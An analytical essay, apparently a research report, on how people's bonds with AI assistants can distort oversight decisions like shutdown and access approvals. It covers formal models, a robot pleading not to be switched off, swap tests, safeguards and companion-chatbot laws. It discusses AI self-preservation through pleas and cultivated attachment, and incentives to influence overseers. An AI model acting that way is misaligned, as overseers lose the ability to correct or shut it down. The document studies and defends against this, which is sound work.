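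Simple models also make it easier to see what they leave out. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls being hired at 23 to run a large Finnish company's planning model, which had thousands of variables. The factories that supplied the data wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. He suggested giving up on the model and worked out small ones for the factories that seemed suited to them. When he explained a small model's recommendation to the factory's staff, he could find out what the model was missing. Readers of the off-switch game can likewise quickly see that π depends only on U. A simulation with a hundred psychological variables might contain the same assumption where nobody would look for it.

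A neutral human is also a necessary benchmark. We can interpret the gap between 0.8 and 0.3 in the manager's decisions only because we know a neutral manager would have none.

In some settings the assumption is probably close to true. A committee that sees only the file has no bond with the AI that made the request, and neither does a fixed rule, such as a cap on payments. Even when a person does have a bond with the AI, it may not affect their decision if the request is clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. The experiments on belief also suggest that a friendly manner makes little difference to what people accept from an AI they have just met, so the assumption may hold fairly well for first encounters.

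People's quirks matter even less if they are unrelated to what the AI does. Some overseers will be too lenient and others too strict, and across a large organisation much of this may cancel out. But if an AI makes all its overseers a little more lenient, the effect doesn't cancel out, and companies often deploy the same model to thousands of people at once.

The assumption is least safe when the person who works with an AI every day also decides what it may do, as the manager does. How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If someone uses the off-switch game to estimate the value of human oversight, ignoring a weak bond will make the estimate somewhat too high, and they can allow for that. But the game can't show whether an AI would gain by making itself liked, because the assumption makes the answer no, even with better data on the risks, the payoffs or the AI's track record.

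## Can the models be extended to include a relationship?

Researchers can add a relationship to the standard models fairly easily. A bond might change what a person believes about an AI, what she wants for it or how she errs in judging it, and the AI's behaviour might strengthen the bond over time. Each of these effects has a workable formula, but the same behaviour usually fits several formulas, and nobody has settled which preferences an AI should serve once a bond has changed them.

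### Trust as a belief

Suppose the building manager's assistant tells her that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, which she had considered 30% likely. Let r be her estimate of its reliability, meaning the probability that it gives the right answer whether or not the supplier is in trouble. By Bayes' rule, her new belief is

P(bankrupt | assertion) = 0.3r / (0.3r + 0.7(1 − r))

Her belief rises to 0.39 if r is 0.6 and to 0.79 if r is 0.9. A bond could influence her by raising her estimate of r from 0.6 to 0.9 while the assistant's true reliability stays at 0.6. She would then be about twice as confident as she should be, even though she applied the rule correctly.

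She might also misjudge the assistant's motives. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, treat a source's bias separately from its expertise and assume that a biased source makes whichever claim suits it, true or not. Two experiments on political claims supported the model's predictions about how people respond. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that wider access would save money, and assumes that the assistant knows whether it would. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant would recommend wider access whether or not it saved money, its recommendation should raise her belief only to 32%. If she is fond of the assistant and puts that chance at 20%, her belief rises to 68%. She could therefore trust the assistant far too much even if she is right about its competence.

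Treating trust as a belief about reliability fits the experiment in which students who received feedback gave in far more often to an AI that had been right than to one that had been wrong. It also implies, as *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* explains, that an implausible claim should make people doubt the source as well as the claim. Suppose the manager is 80% sure that her assistant is always right and thinks it otherwise guesses at random, which gives an r of 0.9. If it then asserts something she considers only 1% likely, the 80% should fall to about 7%. Researchers could test this prediction on people who are fond of an AI. If their trust survives a series of absurd claims, it is probably not just a belief about reliability.

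This extension can't explain favours for which reliability is irrelevant, such as comparing colours for a helpful computer in Fogg and Nass's experiment.

### Care as a preference

A person may also grant a request because she would mind refusing it. The simplest way to represent this is to add a personal cost, k, that she pays when she switches off an AI she cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested several additions to the off-switch game, including a cost to the robot for disabling its switch. The attachment cost k is instead a cost to the human for using the switch. If leaving the AI on is worth U to her apart from the bond, she now leaves it on whenever

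U + k > 0

In the earlier example, the AI's proposed action was worth +10 with probability 0.5, −4 with probability 0.3 and −20 with probability 0.2. Increasing k changes the result as follows:

| Attachment cost k | Actions she allows | Probability that the AI stays on | Average value, leaving out k | Average value, counting k as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 only | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | +10 and −4 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
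| 25 | all three | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The last two columns differ only when k is 5, because she then switches the AI off a fifth of the time and loses 5 each time. When k is 25, she never switches the AI off, so she never loses the 25. A survey of how people felt after shutting down an AI would therefore miss the people with the strongest bonds.

If k is real distress, the manager isn't making a mistake when she allows the mildly harmful action. Blocking it would avoid a loss of 4 but cause her distress of 5, so her average result would fall from 2.8 to 2.5. But if the firm bears the loss of 4 and she bears the distress, she is sparing her own feelings at the firm's expense.

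An AI that learns from her decisions should also allow for k. When k is 5, her permission means only that an action is no worse than −5, so the action still has a 37.5% chance of being the mildly harmful one. An AI that assumed k was zero would be certain that the action was good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows that the human in its model has no incentive to lie to the robot, but a person whose attachment raises k above zero could mislead the robot without lying.

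k presumably varies a lot. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports surveys in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. ChatGPT users placed it below all their human relationships.

De Freitas also argues that two things make it costly to leave an AI companion. The user loses a source of comfort, and also abandons something that seems to need them. We can write this as

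k = m + ηW

where m is how much she would miss the AI, W is how much she thinks it would be harmed, and η is the weight she gives to its welfare. Saving a retired model's weights might reduce W, but would do nothing about m if she could no longer talk to it.

De Freitas predicts that stronger attachment will make an AI's shows of distress more effective at keeping people talking. The two parts of k would then amplify each other instead of adding up. But when Horstmann and colleagues had the robot Nao plead not to be switched off, its plea had no detectably greater effect after a friendly conversation than after a businesslike one (p = 0.46). Participants spent only ten minutes with the robot, though, which is hardly long enough to become attached to it.

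Unlike a belief about reliability, care explains why people comforted a chatbot they knew couldn't feel anything. A fixed k is worse at explaining why a single sentence from Nao changed what people did, since they can hardly have become more attached to it while it was speaking.

### Guilt that depends on expectations

A plea might work by changing what people think the AI expects of them. Ordinary game theory has trouble representing this because its payoffs depend on what happens, not on what the players think about it. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced games in which payoffs can also depend on beliefs. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) generalised the approach, which can represent emotions, the wish to repay good intentions and concern about other people's opinions.

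For the manager, a simple version would be

k = g × q

where q is the probability she gives to the assistant's expecting to stay, and g is how guilty she would feel about disappointing a firm expectation. Let g be 10. If she doubts that it expects anything (q = 0.1), switching it off costs her 1. If it then writes that it is looking forward to doing next year's accounts with her, and q rises to 0.5, the cost becomes 5. In the example above, that is enough for her to allow the mildly harmful action. She has learned nothing about the action, and she is no fonder of the assistant than she was a minute ago.

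Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, acknowledge that the general theory is abstract and gives little guidance on how to model a particular emotion. The theory involves endless layers of beliefs about beliefs. It also faces a difficulty specific to AI. Game theorists usually look for equilibria, in which the players' beliefs about each other are correct, but the manager may never find out whether her AI assistant expected anything, so her guilt could rest indefinitely on a false belief.

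### Favouritism between people

Economists have studied a similar problem in human workplaces, where bosses judge people they like. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who reports on a worker's performance. Her utility is

her own pay + η × the worker's pay

where η is positive if she likes the worker and negative if she dislikes them. The firm has its own rough measure of the worker's performance and cuts her pay when her report departs from it. Let τ be how much each point in her report adds to the worker's pay, and let λ be how heavily the firm penalises her for departing from its measure. She gains ητ from each point by which she inflates the report, while the penalty grows with the square of the inflation. The best amount for her is therefore

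inflation = ητ / λ

Doubling what the worker stands to gain doubles the rating inflation, and doubling the penalty halves it. Prendergast and Topel cite evidence that real supervisors distort their ratings more when money depends on them. If the same holds for AI, a manager might rate her assistant accurately every week but exaggerate its performance when her firm is deciding whether to replace it.

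They also found that favouritism can benefit a firm. Supervisors value the power to help people they like, so a firm that allows it may be able to pay supervisors less. A company might likewise tolerate a little favouritism towards an AI if it makes employees happier in their jobs, though not from employees who decide whether the AI is safe.

The model assumes that η averages zero across supervisors, which may not hold for an AI trained to be likeable. It also assumes that the supervisor discovers η on meeting the worker and that the worker can't change it, although later economists have added ingratiation to the model.

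In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) argues that when managers have discretion, employees waste time trying to influence them. He concludes that organisations should limit discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organisation. Choosing between two equally good AI assistants might be such a decision, but deciding whether to switch off a faulty one isn't, because the organisation has a lot to lose.

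### Bias in the evaluation

Sometimes a bond may change a decision without changing anything the person believes or wants. The manager might approve a request because it arrived in a friendly tone on a busy afternoon, and wish she hadn't when she reads it again. We can represent this by adding a bias b to the noisy rule from the off-switch game:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U + b)/T))

As before, a larger T means more random mistakes. The bias makes her more likely to permit each action, but unlike k, it isn't something she would lose by refusing.

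The experiment with the eight-page essay fits this description, since people were more willing to read the essay for a stranger who seemed similar to them. But they might also have enjoyed helping someone similar, which would be a preference.

A small bias can even improve decisions. When T is 5 and there is no bias, the decisions of the person in the off-switch example yield 3.96 on average. A bias of 2 raises this to 4.00, because she blocks the good action less often and this gain slightly outweighs the extra harm she allows. A bias of 25 reduces it to 0.89. Someone who is too suspicious of AI might therefore decide better after growing a little fond of it, but this would be luck, since the fondness doesn't depend on whether the AI's proposals are good.

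This extension can fit almost anything a person does, because researchers can choose a value of b afterwards to account for it. It becomes useful only if they say in advance what changes b, such as a name, a compliment or a friendly tone, and by roughly how much.

### A relationship that changes over time

So far r, k and b have been fixed numbers, but an assistant's behaviour over seven months could change all of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a framework for this. Standard models of learning agents have a state of the world, s, which changes with the AI's action, a, and a fixed rule for how good each result is. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Both can change at each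 step, with probabilities

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

The manager's trust, attachment and bias can all be part of θ. Suppose for simplicity that only her attachment cost changes, that a tenth of it fades each week, and that a week of warm behaviour adds 1:

next week's k = 0.9 × this week's k + 1

Starting from zero, k passes 4 after five weeks, and she stops blocking the mildly harmful action. After seven months k is about 9.6. It can never exceed 10, so she will always block the very harmful action. If the assistant became strictly neutral at seven months, k would take nine weeks to fall below 4, so an organisation that made its AI less charming just before an important review would be acting too late.

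The numbers are invented, and the UK trial of adjustable warmth suggests that the real process is more complicated. People's sadness at parting grew while the warm AIs became less engaging, so the model would need at least two numbers to represent the relationship. Kirk and colleagues also needed a curve with squared and cubed terms to describe how attachment varied with the AI's warmth. Nobody has measured how quickly such a bond fades.

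The user and the assistant also influence each other. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so repeated use isn't necessarily evidence of a fixed preference. If the manager starts most mornings by chatting to her assistant, she may always have wanted someone to chat to, or the assistant may have got her into the habit. The paper adds that this feedback doesn't always escalate.

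Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a more detailed version that separates beliefs from preferences, so that trust and care are no longer lumped together. It also separates the AI's actions from the way its designers have set up the interaction. The manager's attachment would come from the assistant's training if it had learned to ask about her son, and from the product's design if the vendor had scheduled a cheerful message every morning. Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch, and someone would still have to estimate the person's hidden beliefs and preferences from her behaviour.

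Even the simpler framework can reveal an incentive that a model with a neutral human leaves out. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it makes the person's θ develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. Whether this incentive exists can depend on the period over which the AI maximises reward. Suppose an assistant gives up 2 units of reward a week for five weeks to cultivate a bond, then gains 1 extra unit a week. It comes out ahead only after week 15, so an AI trained to maximise its reward over a single conversation has no incentive to cultivate the bond.

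Shorter horizons don't remove every such incentive. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses readers' trust later, but a system that looks only one step ahead accounts only for the click. Flattery could work the same way. The definition also requires specifying what counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard in practice. For an assistant that someone uses every day, it could mean silence, a neutral tone or a different assistant, and each would give a different measure of the assistant's influence.

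### Telling the explanations apart

When Nao asked people not to switch it off, the share who left it on rose from 2.4% to 30.2%. Mistaken belief, care and bias can each explain the whole increase. To see why, take the log-odds of leaving it on, which are the natural logarithm of the probability that a person leaves it on divided by the probability that they don't. With attachment and bias added to the noisy rule, these are

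log-odds = (U + k + b) / T

The increase was 2.9 on this scale. If T is 1, the plea could have added 2.9 to k because people felt sorry for the robot, or 2.9 to b because it flustered them. It could also have changed what they believed, which affects U. If people thought that damaging the robot would be 10 units bad, the plea could have produced the same increase by raising their estimate of the chance of damage from 10% to 39%. The 2.9 is imprecise because only one person left the silent robot on. If two had, it would have been 2.2.

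The most common reason people gave for leaving the robot on was pity, which supports the explanation that they cared about it. But they may also have been unsure what the experimenter wanted. When Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether "you can switch off the robot" had sounded like a request or a free choice, the answers varied widely and averaged close to the middle of the scale. Some people may have taken the robot's plea as a hint that they were supposed to leave it on.

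More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a set of goals plus a "planner", which turns the goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. If the manager keeps her assistant, she may want to keep it and be acting sensibly, have no preference and be acting out of habit, or even want to get rid of it and be systematically acting against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any goals are compatible with any behaviour, given the right planner, so even someone who could predict her every action couldn't work out from her actions alone what she wanted.

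Choosing the simplest explanation may not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, partly informally, that some silly explanations are simpler than the sensible one, and that reversing both the goals and the planner in the sensible explanation produces a silly one that is about as simple. Researchers therefore have to assume something about what people want or how they go wrong. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

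Such assumptions allow some progress. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) specifies in advance what form a bias towards immediate rewards takes, then estimates that bias together with preferences and false beliefs. Even in its simple grid-like world, observing only a few actions often leaves more than one explanation possible.

Experiments can also collect evidence about what people believe. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, did this for a similar problem in research on hiring. Employers in their experiment offered lower wages to American workers than to Indian ones, although the two groups did equally well on the task. When the researchers asked employers about their beliefs, they found that employers wrongly expected Americans to do much worse, which explained most of the gap. With the usual method, they would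 have concluded that employers simply preferred Indians. Employers also adjusted their offers when they saw the true averages. Of the economics papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 7% had allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

Someone who favours a familiar AI over an equally good newcomer is discriminating in much the same sense. Researchers could ask her to estimate each system's error rate before she decides, and then change one feature of the situation at a time:

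| What the researchers change | If the cause is mistaken trust | If the cause is care for the AI | If the cause is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's mistakes cost ten times as much | Its effect grows about tenfold | Its effect stays the same | Its effect probably stays the same |
| People see verified error rates | The gap shrinks | The gap remains | The gap remains |
| The AI they switch off will keep running elsewhere | The gap remains | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |
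| People see both decisions side by side and can revise them | They defend the gap by citing reliability | They defend it by citing the AI's welfare | They remove it |

The first row works because a mistaken probability matters more when more is at stake. If the manager overestimates the chance that a payment is safe by 20 percentage points, she underestimates the expected loss by £20 when the possible loss is £100 and by £200 when it is £1,000. Her affection for the assistant doesn't grow with the size of the payment. If her main concern is that she would miss the assistant, the third change would help only if she could still talk to it.

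These tests wouldn't separate the causes perfectly. Someone who can't bear to switch off an AI may convince herself that it is safe, so that her care for it produces a mistaken belief. Bohren and colleagues suggest that new information can help distinguish such cases, because it should correct an honest mistake but not one that covers for a preference. Many people will also be influenced in more than one way at once, so an experiment would have to estimate how much each contributes.

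### Which preferences should the AI serve?

Suppose that in January the manager wanted the cheapest accurate assistant, and by August she wants to keep the one she has, even though a better one is available. An AI that is supposed to do what she wants could follow either her January preference or her August one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such cases and found that each either rewards influence that the person might object to or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

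One natural choice is to score each of the AI's actions by what the person wants at the time. In an example from the paper, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him one scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. Over three or more steps, the AI gets the highest score by converting him. An assistant could similarly raise its total score by asking personal questions that irritate the person at first but lead to months of affection.

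Judging everything by the person's final preferences is worse, because it ignores their early objections. Carroll and colleagues argue that training language models on people's ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a reply only after it has had the chance to influence them.

The manager's preferences in January seem safer, because she formed them before the bond. They may also be fairly stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for an ideal AI, and 92% agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences. But people can easily agree with their own words about AI in general, and the study didn't measure whether participants had changed their minds about a particular AI.

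Using early preferences would also stop people from learning. The manager may have discovered since January that a considerate assistant makes her working day better. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

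Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the user might hold. If the manager in January would have found the friendly messages a waste of time, the assistant shouldn't send them, however much she would enjoy them in August. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations, and Carroll and colleagues concede much the same.

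Kanwal and Tran would instead allow influence within limits. They would limit how far an AI may set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and how much she would regret the whole course of events, looking back at the end. The limit on regret would catch an assistant that she came to resent, but it would be much less useful against one that she came to love, because she would be looking back with the preferences that the bond had given her. Their proposed limits on manipulation would have to deal with that case.

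A change in what someone wants isn't in itself evidence of harm. Kirk and colleagues note that in healthy human relationships, too, attachment can deepen while the initial excitement fades. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response depends on why a preference changed. An AI should generally respect a change that came from thinking harder about a question, and perhaps not one that came from paying less attention. For the manager, this means finding out whether she now trusts the assistant for good reasons, cares about it or has stopped reading its requests carefully. We can't fully answer which preferences to serve until we can tell these causes apart.

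### Who gains from the attachment?

In the off-switch example, the AI's incentive to create an attachment cost depends on its objective. An AI that maximises the manager's welfare has reason not to create one. Raising k from 0 to 5 reduces the value of her decisions from 5 to 3.8, or to 2.8 if her distress counts, and raising k to 25 reduces that value to −0.2. An AI rewarded for staying on has reason to create one, because the same increases in k raise its chance of staying on from 50% to 80% and then to 100%.

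The welfare-maximising AI might still create a bond if she enjoyed it enough. If a k of 5 came with friendly conversations worth more than 2.2 to her, she would be better off overall. But an assistant can be good company without claiming that it would suffer if she left, so the welfare-maximising AI would try to give her that company without making her feel guilty about leaving.

An AI that inherits a strong bond is in a harder position. Suppose k is already 25, and the manager would feel the loss however the assistant was switched off. By her current preferences, even the action worth −20 is better for her than losing the assistant. An AI that faithfully served those preferences would conclude that it should stay on and take the harmful action. It could avoid this by ignoring her grief, but then it would be overriding something she really feels. It could also gradually become less personal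 until she minded the loss less, but that would also change what she wants.

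## How can this influence be detected and reduced, and at what cost?

The most direct way to detect a bond's influence is to compare how often people with and without a bond to an AI approve the same request. The best way to reduce it is probably to have someone who doesn't work with the AI decide on its requests, using criteria written in advance, though nobody seems to have tested this. Lawmakers have concentrated on children and companion apps, and the laws in California, New York and China don't cover workplace assistants like the building manager's.

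### The swap test

The manager can give her file to a colleague to see whether they reach the same decision, but a single disagreement could have many causes. A swap test makes the same comparison with many people. Everyone sees the same request, reasons and track record, and only their bond with the system differs.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 400 people to work with either a warm or a cold assistant for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did in the UK trial. The assistant then asks to make payments without approval. If 124 of the 200 people with the warm assistant agree (62%) and 100 of the 200 with the cold one do (50%), the estimated effect is 12 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. With 50 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from −7 to 31 points, and the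 researchers couldn't rule out that warmth had no effect.

The comparison would need about 265 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 12 points, and about 1,560 in each for an effect of 5 points. A large AI developer could manage that, but a building firm couldn't. The comparison would also understate the effect of a bond, because people grow somewhat attached to cold assistants too.

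The familiar and unfamiliar assistants must have the same track record because a clean record is a good reason to approve a request. Suppose a clean record raises approval from 50% to 70%, and a bond adds another 12 points. If only the familiar assistant had a clean record, researchers would find a 32-point gap and might attribute all of it to the bond, even though 20 of those points would be a justified response to the record. If the familiar assistant had made mistakes, its record could instead hide the bond's effect.

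Keeping an AI's record the same while varying its warmth is hard, because making an AI warmer can also make it more sycophantic and less accurate. Researchers would need to script the answers that count towards the record and vary only the tone. It helps that people can like one AI more than another without finding it more useful, as Kirk and colleagues found in the UK trial.

A difference in approval rates between people with a warm assistant and people with a cold one doesn't show which group decided better. People with a cold assistant may refuse sensible requests because the assistant irritates them. So the test should include some requests that a careful person would refuse, such as sending a supplier's payment to a new bank account that nobody has checked.

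A company that can't randomly assign assistants will struggle to tell whether fondness for an AI makes employees lenient, because the employees who grow fond of it may be lenient people in general. It could ask both daily users and outsiders to judge identical requests, some under the familiar assistant's name and some under an unknown system's. Suppose daily users approve 70% of the familiar assistant's requests and 55% of the unknown system's, while outsiders approve 52% and 50%. The familiar name raises approval by 15 points among daily users and 2 among outsiders, and general leniency can't explain the 13-point difference.

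### Testing the AI's behaviour

Before anyone has formed a bond with a model, developers can also check whether it invites one. Kirk and colleagues measured relationship-seeking in 100 models by having GPT-4.1 rate each model's replies to 100 prompts on a ten-point scale. The scores rose by almost a point a year between 2023 and 2025.

*INTIMA* (2025) tests how models respond when a user treats them as a companion. It uses 368 prompts based on patterns in Reddit posts to find out whether a model reinforces, resists or misunderstands the user's behaviour. Another benchmark, AnthroBench, uses language models to look for 13 behaviours, including claims to have emotions, a personal history or a body, and explicit references to a relationship with the user.

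*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies AnthroBench to conversations in which people disclose personal matters, and scores replies from human supporters the same way. The human comparison is useful because AnthroBench also measures empathy and validation, which any decent colleague shows. A high score on those might only mean that a model is good at comforting people.

These tests are a quick way to compare models, but they measure the AI's behaviour, not its effect on people. The most relationship-seeking version in the UK trial produced less attachment than a milder one, so a higher score doesn't always mean a stronger bond. AnthroBench's list also omits asking for more access and pleading to stay on.

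A developer worried about oversight could adapt the tests by having the same conversation with a model twice. The first time, the developer tells the model that the user is an intern, and the second time, that the user will decide next week whether to replace the model. If the model is much warmer to the second user, the developer should find out why, even if the model's average score is low.

### Safeguards

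A bond can lead to a bad decision through a mistaken belief, care for the AI or bias in the evaluation. Safeguards differ in which of these they address:

| Safeguard | Mistaken belief | Care for the AI | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the partner is an AI | Corrects the belief that it is human | Little effect | Little effect |
| Limits on claimed feelings and pleas | Removes weak evidence that it has feelings | Removes a cause of pity and guilt | Removes a distraction |
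| A separate approver | The approver judges the record afresh | The approver wouldn't miss the AI | The approver hasn't got used to saying yes |
| Criteria written in advance | Settle how much evidence is enough | Leave less room to act on it | Leave less room for it |
| User education | Teaches people when AI goes wrong | Little effect, as far as anyone knows | May help people notice it |

Disclosure matters most when people would otherwise think they were talking to a human, like the participants who befriended an AI agent over WhatsApp. But it doesn't prevent a bond, because people can grow closer to a partner, and even comfort it, while knowing it is an AI. The manager has always known her assistant is an AI, so she would learn nothing new from a reminder.

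Of the ways to reduce this influence, limiting an AI's pleas has the best experimental support. People were far more likely to leave the robot Nao on when it pleaded not to be switched off, while its friendliness made no detectable difference. A developer might therefore be able to prevent much of the harm by forbidding pleas, without making its AI less friendly.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes interfaces that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. A plea to be kept from the manager's assistant might not fit this definition, because keeping the assistant could suit her and harm only her firm. A rule meant to protect oversight would also have to cover harm to the people an overseer acts for.

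The rule should still let an AI give reasons. The manager can check a claim like "Stopping now will leave twelve payments half finished", and she would want to hear it. "I'm scared" gives her very little evidence but makes it harder for her to act. If AI systems do have welfare, a ban on expressing distress could hide a real problem. A developer could reduce that risk by letting models report distress to someone who studies their welfare and has no say over whether they are shut down.

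A separate approver is the only safeguard here that removes the bond from the decision. Suppose the manager would approve 95% of her AI assistant's good requests and 40% of its harmful ones, while her accountant, who has never used it, would approve 85% and 15%. If both have to agree and they judge independently, they would approve 81% of the good requests and 6% of the harmful ones. The firm would block most of the harmful requests but also lose nearly a fifth of the good ones.

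However, their judgments may not be independent. If the assistant writes the summary that both of them read, the same omission could mislead both, and as many as 15% of the harmful requests could be approved. The accountant should therefore see the original logs. She should also avoid chatting with the assistant about its requests, or she may soon form a bond with it too. Replacing her every few months might help, but people seem to carry some of their feelings about one AI over to the next.

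The accountant also won't know everything the manager has learned in seven months. The manager can write this down for her, but a manager who is fond of the assistant may describe it too favorably. A second approver also takes time, which is awkward when the assistant asked for access because payments were already late. The firm could limit the delay by having the accountant approve only changes to the assistant's permissions, which are rare, and not every payment.

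Written criteria can make the decision easier for both of them. Before the assistant asks for anything, the firm might decide to let it pay suppliers alone only after it has caught 60 fake invoices in a row. The firm could then be 95% confident, by the same rule of thumb as before, that the assistant misses fewer than about 5% of such fakes. That test is much better evidence of how well the assistant catches fraud than 300 clean drafts of ordinary payments. The firm could also decide in advance, while nobody is upset about losing the assistant, which mistakes will lead it to switch the assistant off.

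Criteria work only if people keep to them. A manager who wants to say yes can find an exception or write lenient criteria in the first place. The criteria may also become outdated when the developer replaces the model, so the firm should repeat the test after every major update.

The evidence for user education is the least relevant. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes that people should experience AI failures in a controlled setting, because being told about them isn't enough. The idea comes from William McGuire's 1961 inoculation theory, which holds that people resist persuasion better after they have met a weak version of it and worked out what is wrong with it. In one field experiment, people who watched 90-second YouTube videos about manipulation techniques became better at recognising those techniques, at a cost of about five cents a view.

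Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested this approach on distortion by AI. He claims a strong link to attachment for only one of the eight skills in the proposed course, an understanding of how AI works, and he calls that link speculative. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy with it. Komissarov concedes that people who know about other AI tools can still get attached to the one they use.

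Overseers might learn to resist this influence better through practice than through explanation. An organisation could have them shut down a test system scripted to beg to stay on, then show them the script. Researchers could easily test whether this makes people quicker to shut down a faulty system later. They should also check whether it makes people ignore good reasons for leaving a system on.

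### Company rules

The leading AI companies have rules on both emotional reliance and human control. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also says Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, would require its models to accept shutdown, but the company had not yet used the draft in training.

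OpenAI's tests are mainly about users' wellbeing. Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules on human control are meant to protect oversight, but they do so through the AI's behaviour. A model that accepts every shutdown order is no safer if the person who should give the order can't bring themselves to do it.

### Laws on companion chatbots

US states have led in regulating companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve with such laws. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most of the rules concern disclosure, suicide and self-harm, the protection of minors, and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

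California's current law requires a companion chatbot to identify itself as AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law doesn't cover chatbots for internal productivity.

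In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to *A Victory for Children*, a summary from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the law includes independent audits and liability for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent, among other things, excessive flattery of children and emotional manipulation that fosters reliance. The version legislators considered in July gave companies until July 2027 to comply with most of its safety requirements.

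New York's newest law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes further but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. With minors, *S. 9051--B* (New York Senate, 2026) forbids chatbots to claim human emotions, express personal opinions, make emotional appeals or use flattery. Companies must treat users as minors until they have checked their age, and a violation can cost up to $25,000. In a memo described in Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the law's sponsor worried about a tactic close to Nao's plea, in which chatbots simulate sadness when young users abandon them, so that guilt keeps the users talking.

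Some of the law's bans have stronger evidence behind them than others. One forbids a chatbot to use personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier. The manager's assistant would break this rule if it asked a teenager how last week's exams went. But in the UK trial, memory did little to increase attachment over a month, at least among adults. The ban might also stop a homework assistant from taking account of a pupil's dyslexia unless the pupil mentions it again every day. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), says several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

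China's rules protect adults as well. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026) and cover services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not induce emotional dependence or keep users talking after they ask to leave. The second ban would cover the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Most fines are no more than about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

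The Chinese rules also forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. This is the closest any of these laws comes to protecting the quality of a decision. But the ban wouldn't cover a decision that suited the manager and harmed her firm, and the rules exclude work assistants. New York's new law likewise exempts systems that businesses use internally or for employee productivity.

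The exemptions make some sense, because the laws are mostly a response to harm to children, and companies already have reason to look after their own money. But companies have less reason to protect outsiders who would be harmed if an employee left a dangerous system running.

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar companion chatbots available to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also apply to some general chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. A month-long trial like the one in the UK is a partial answer, but it is expensive, and few parents would want their child in the group with the most addictive chatbot.

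### What people would lose

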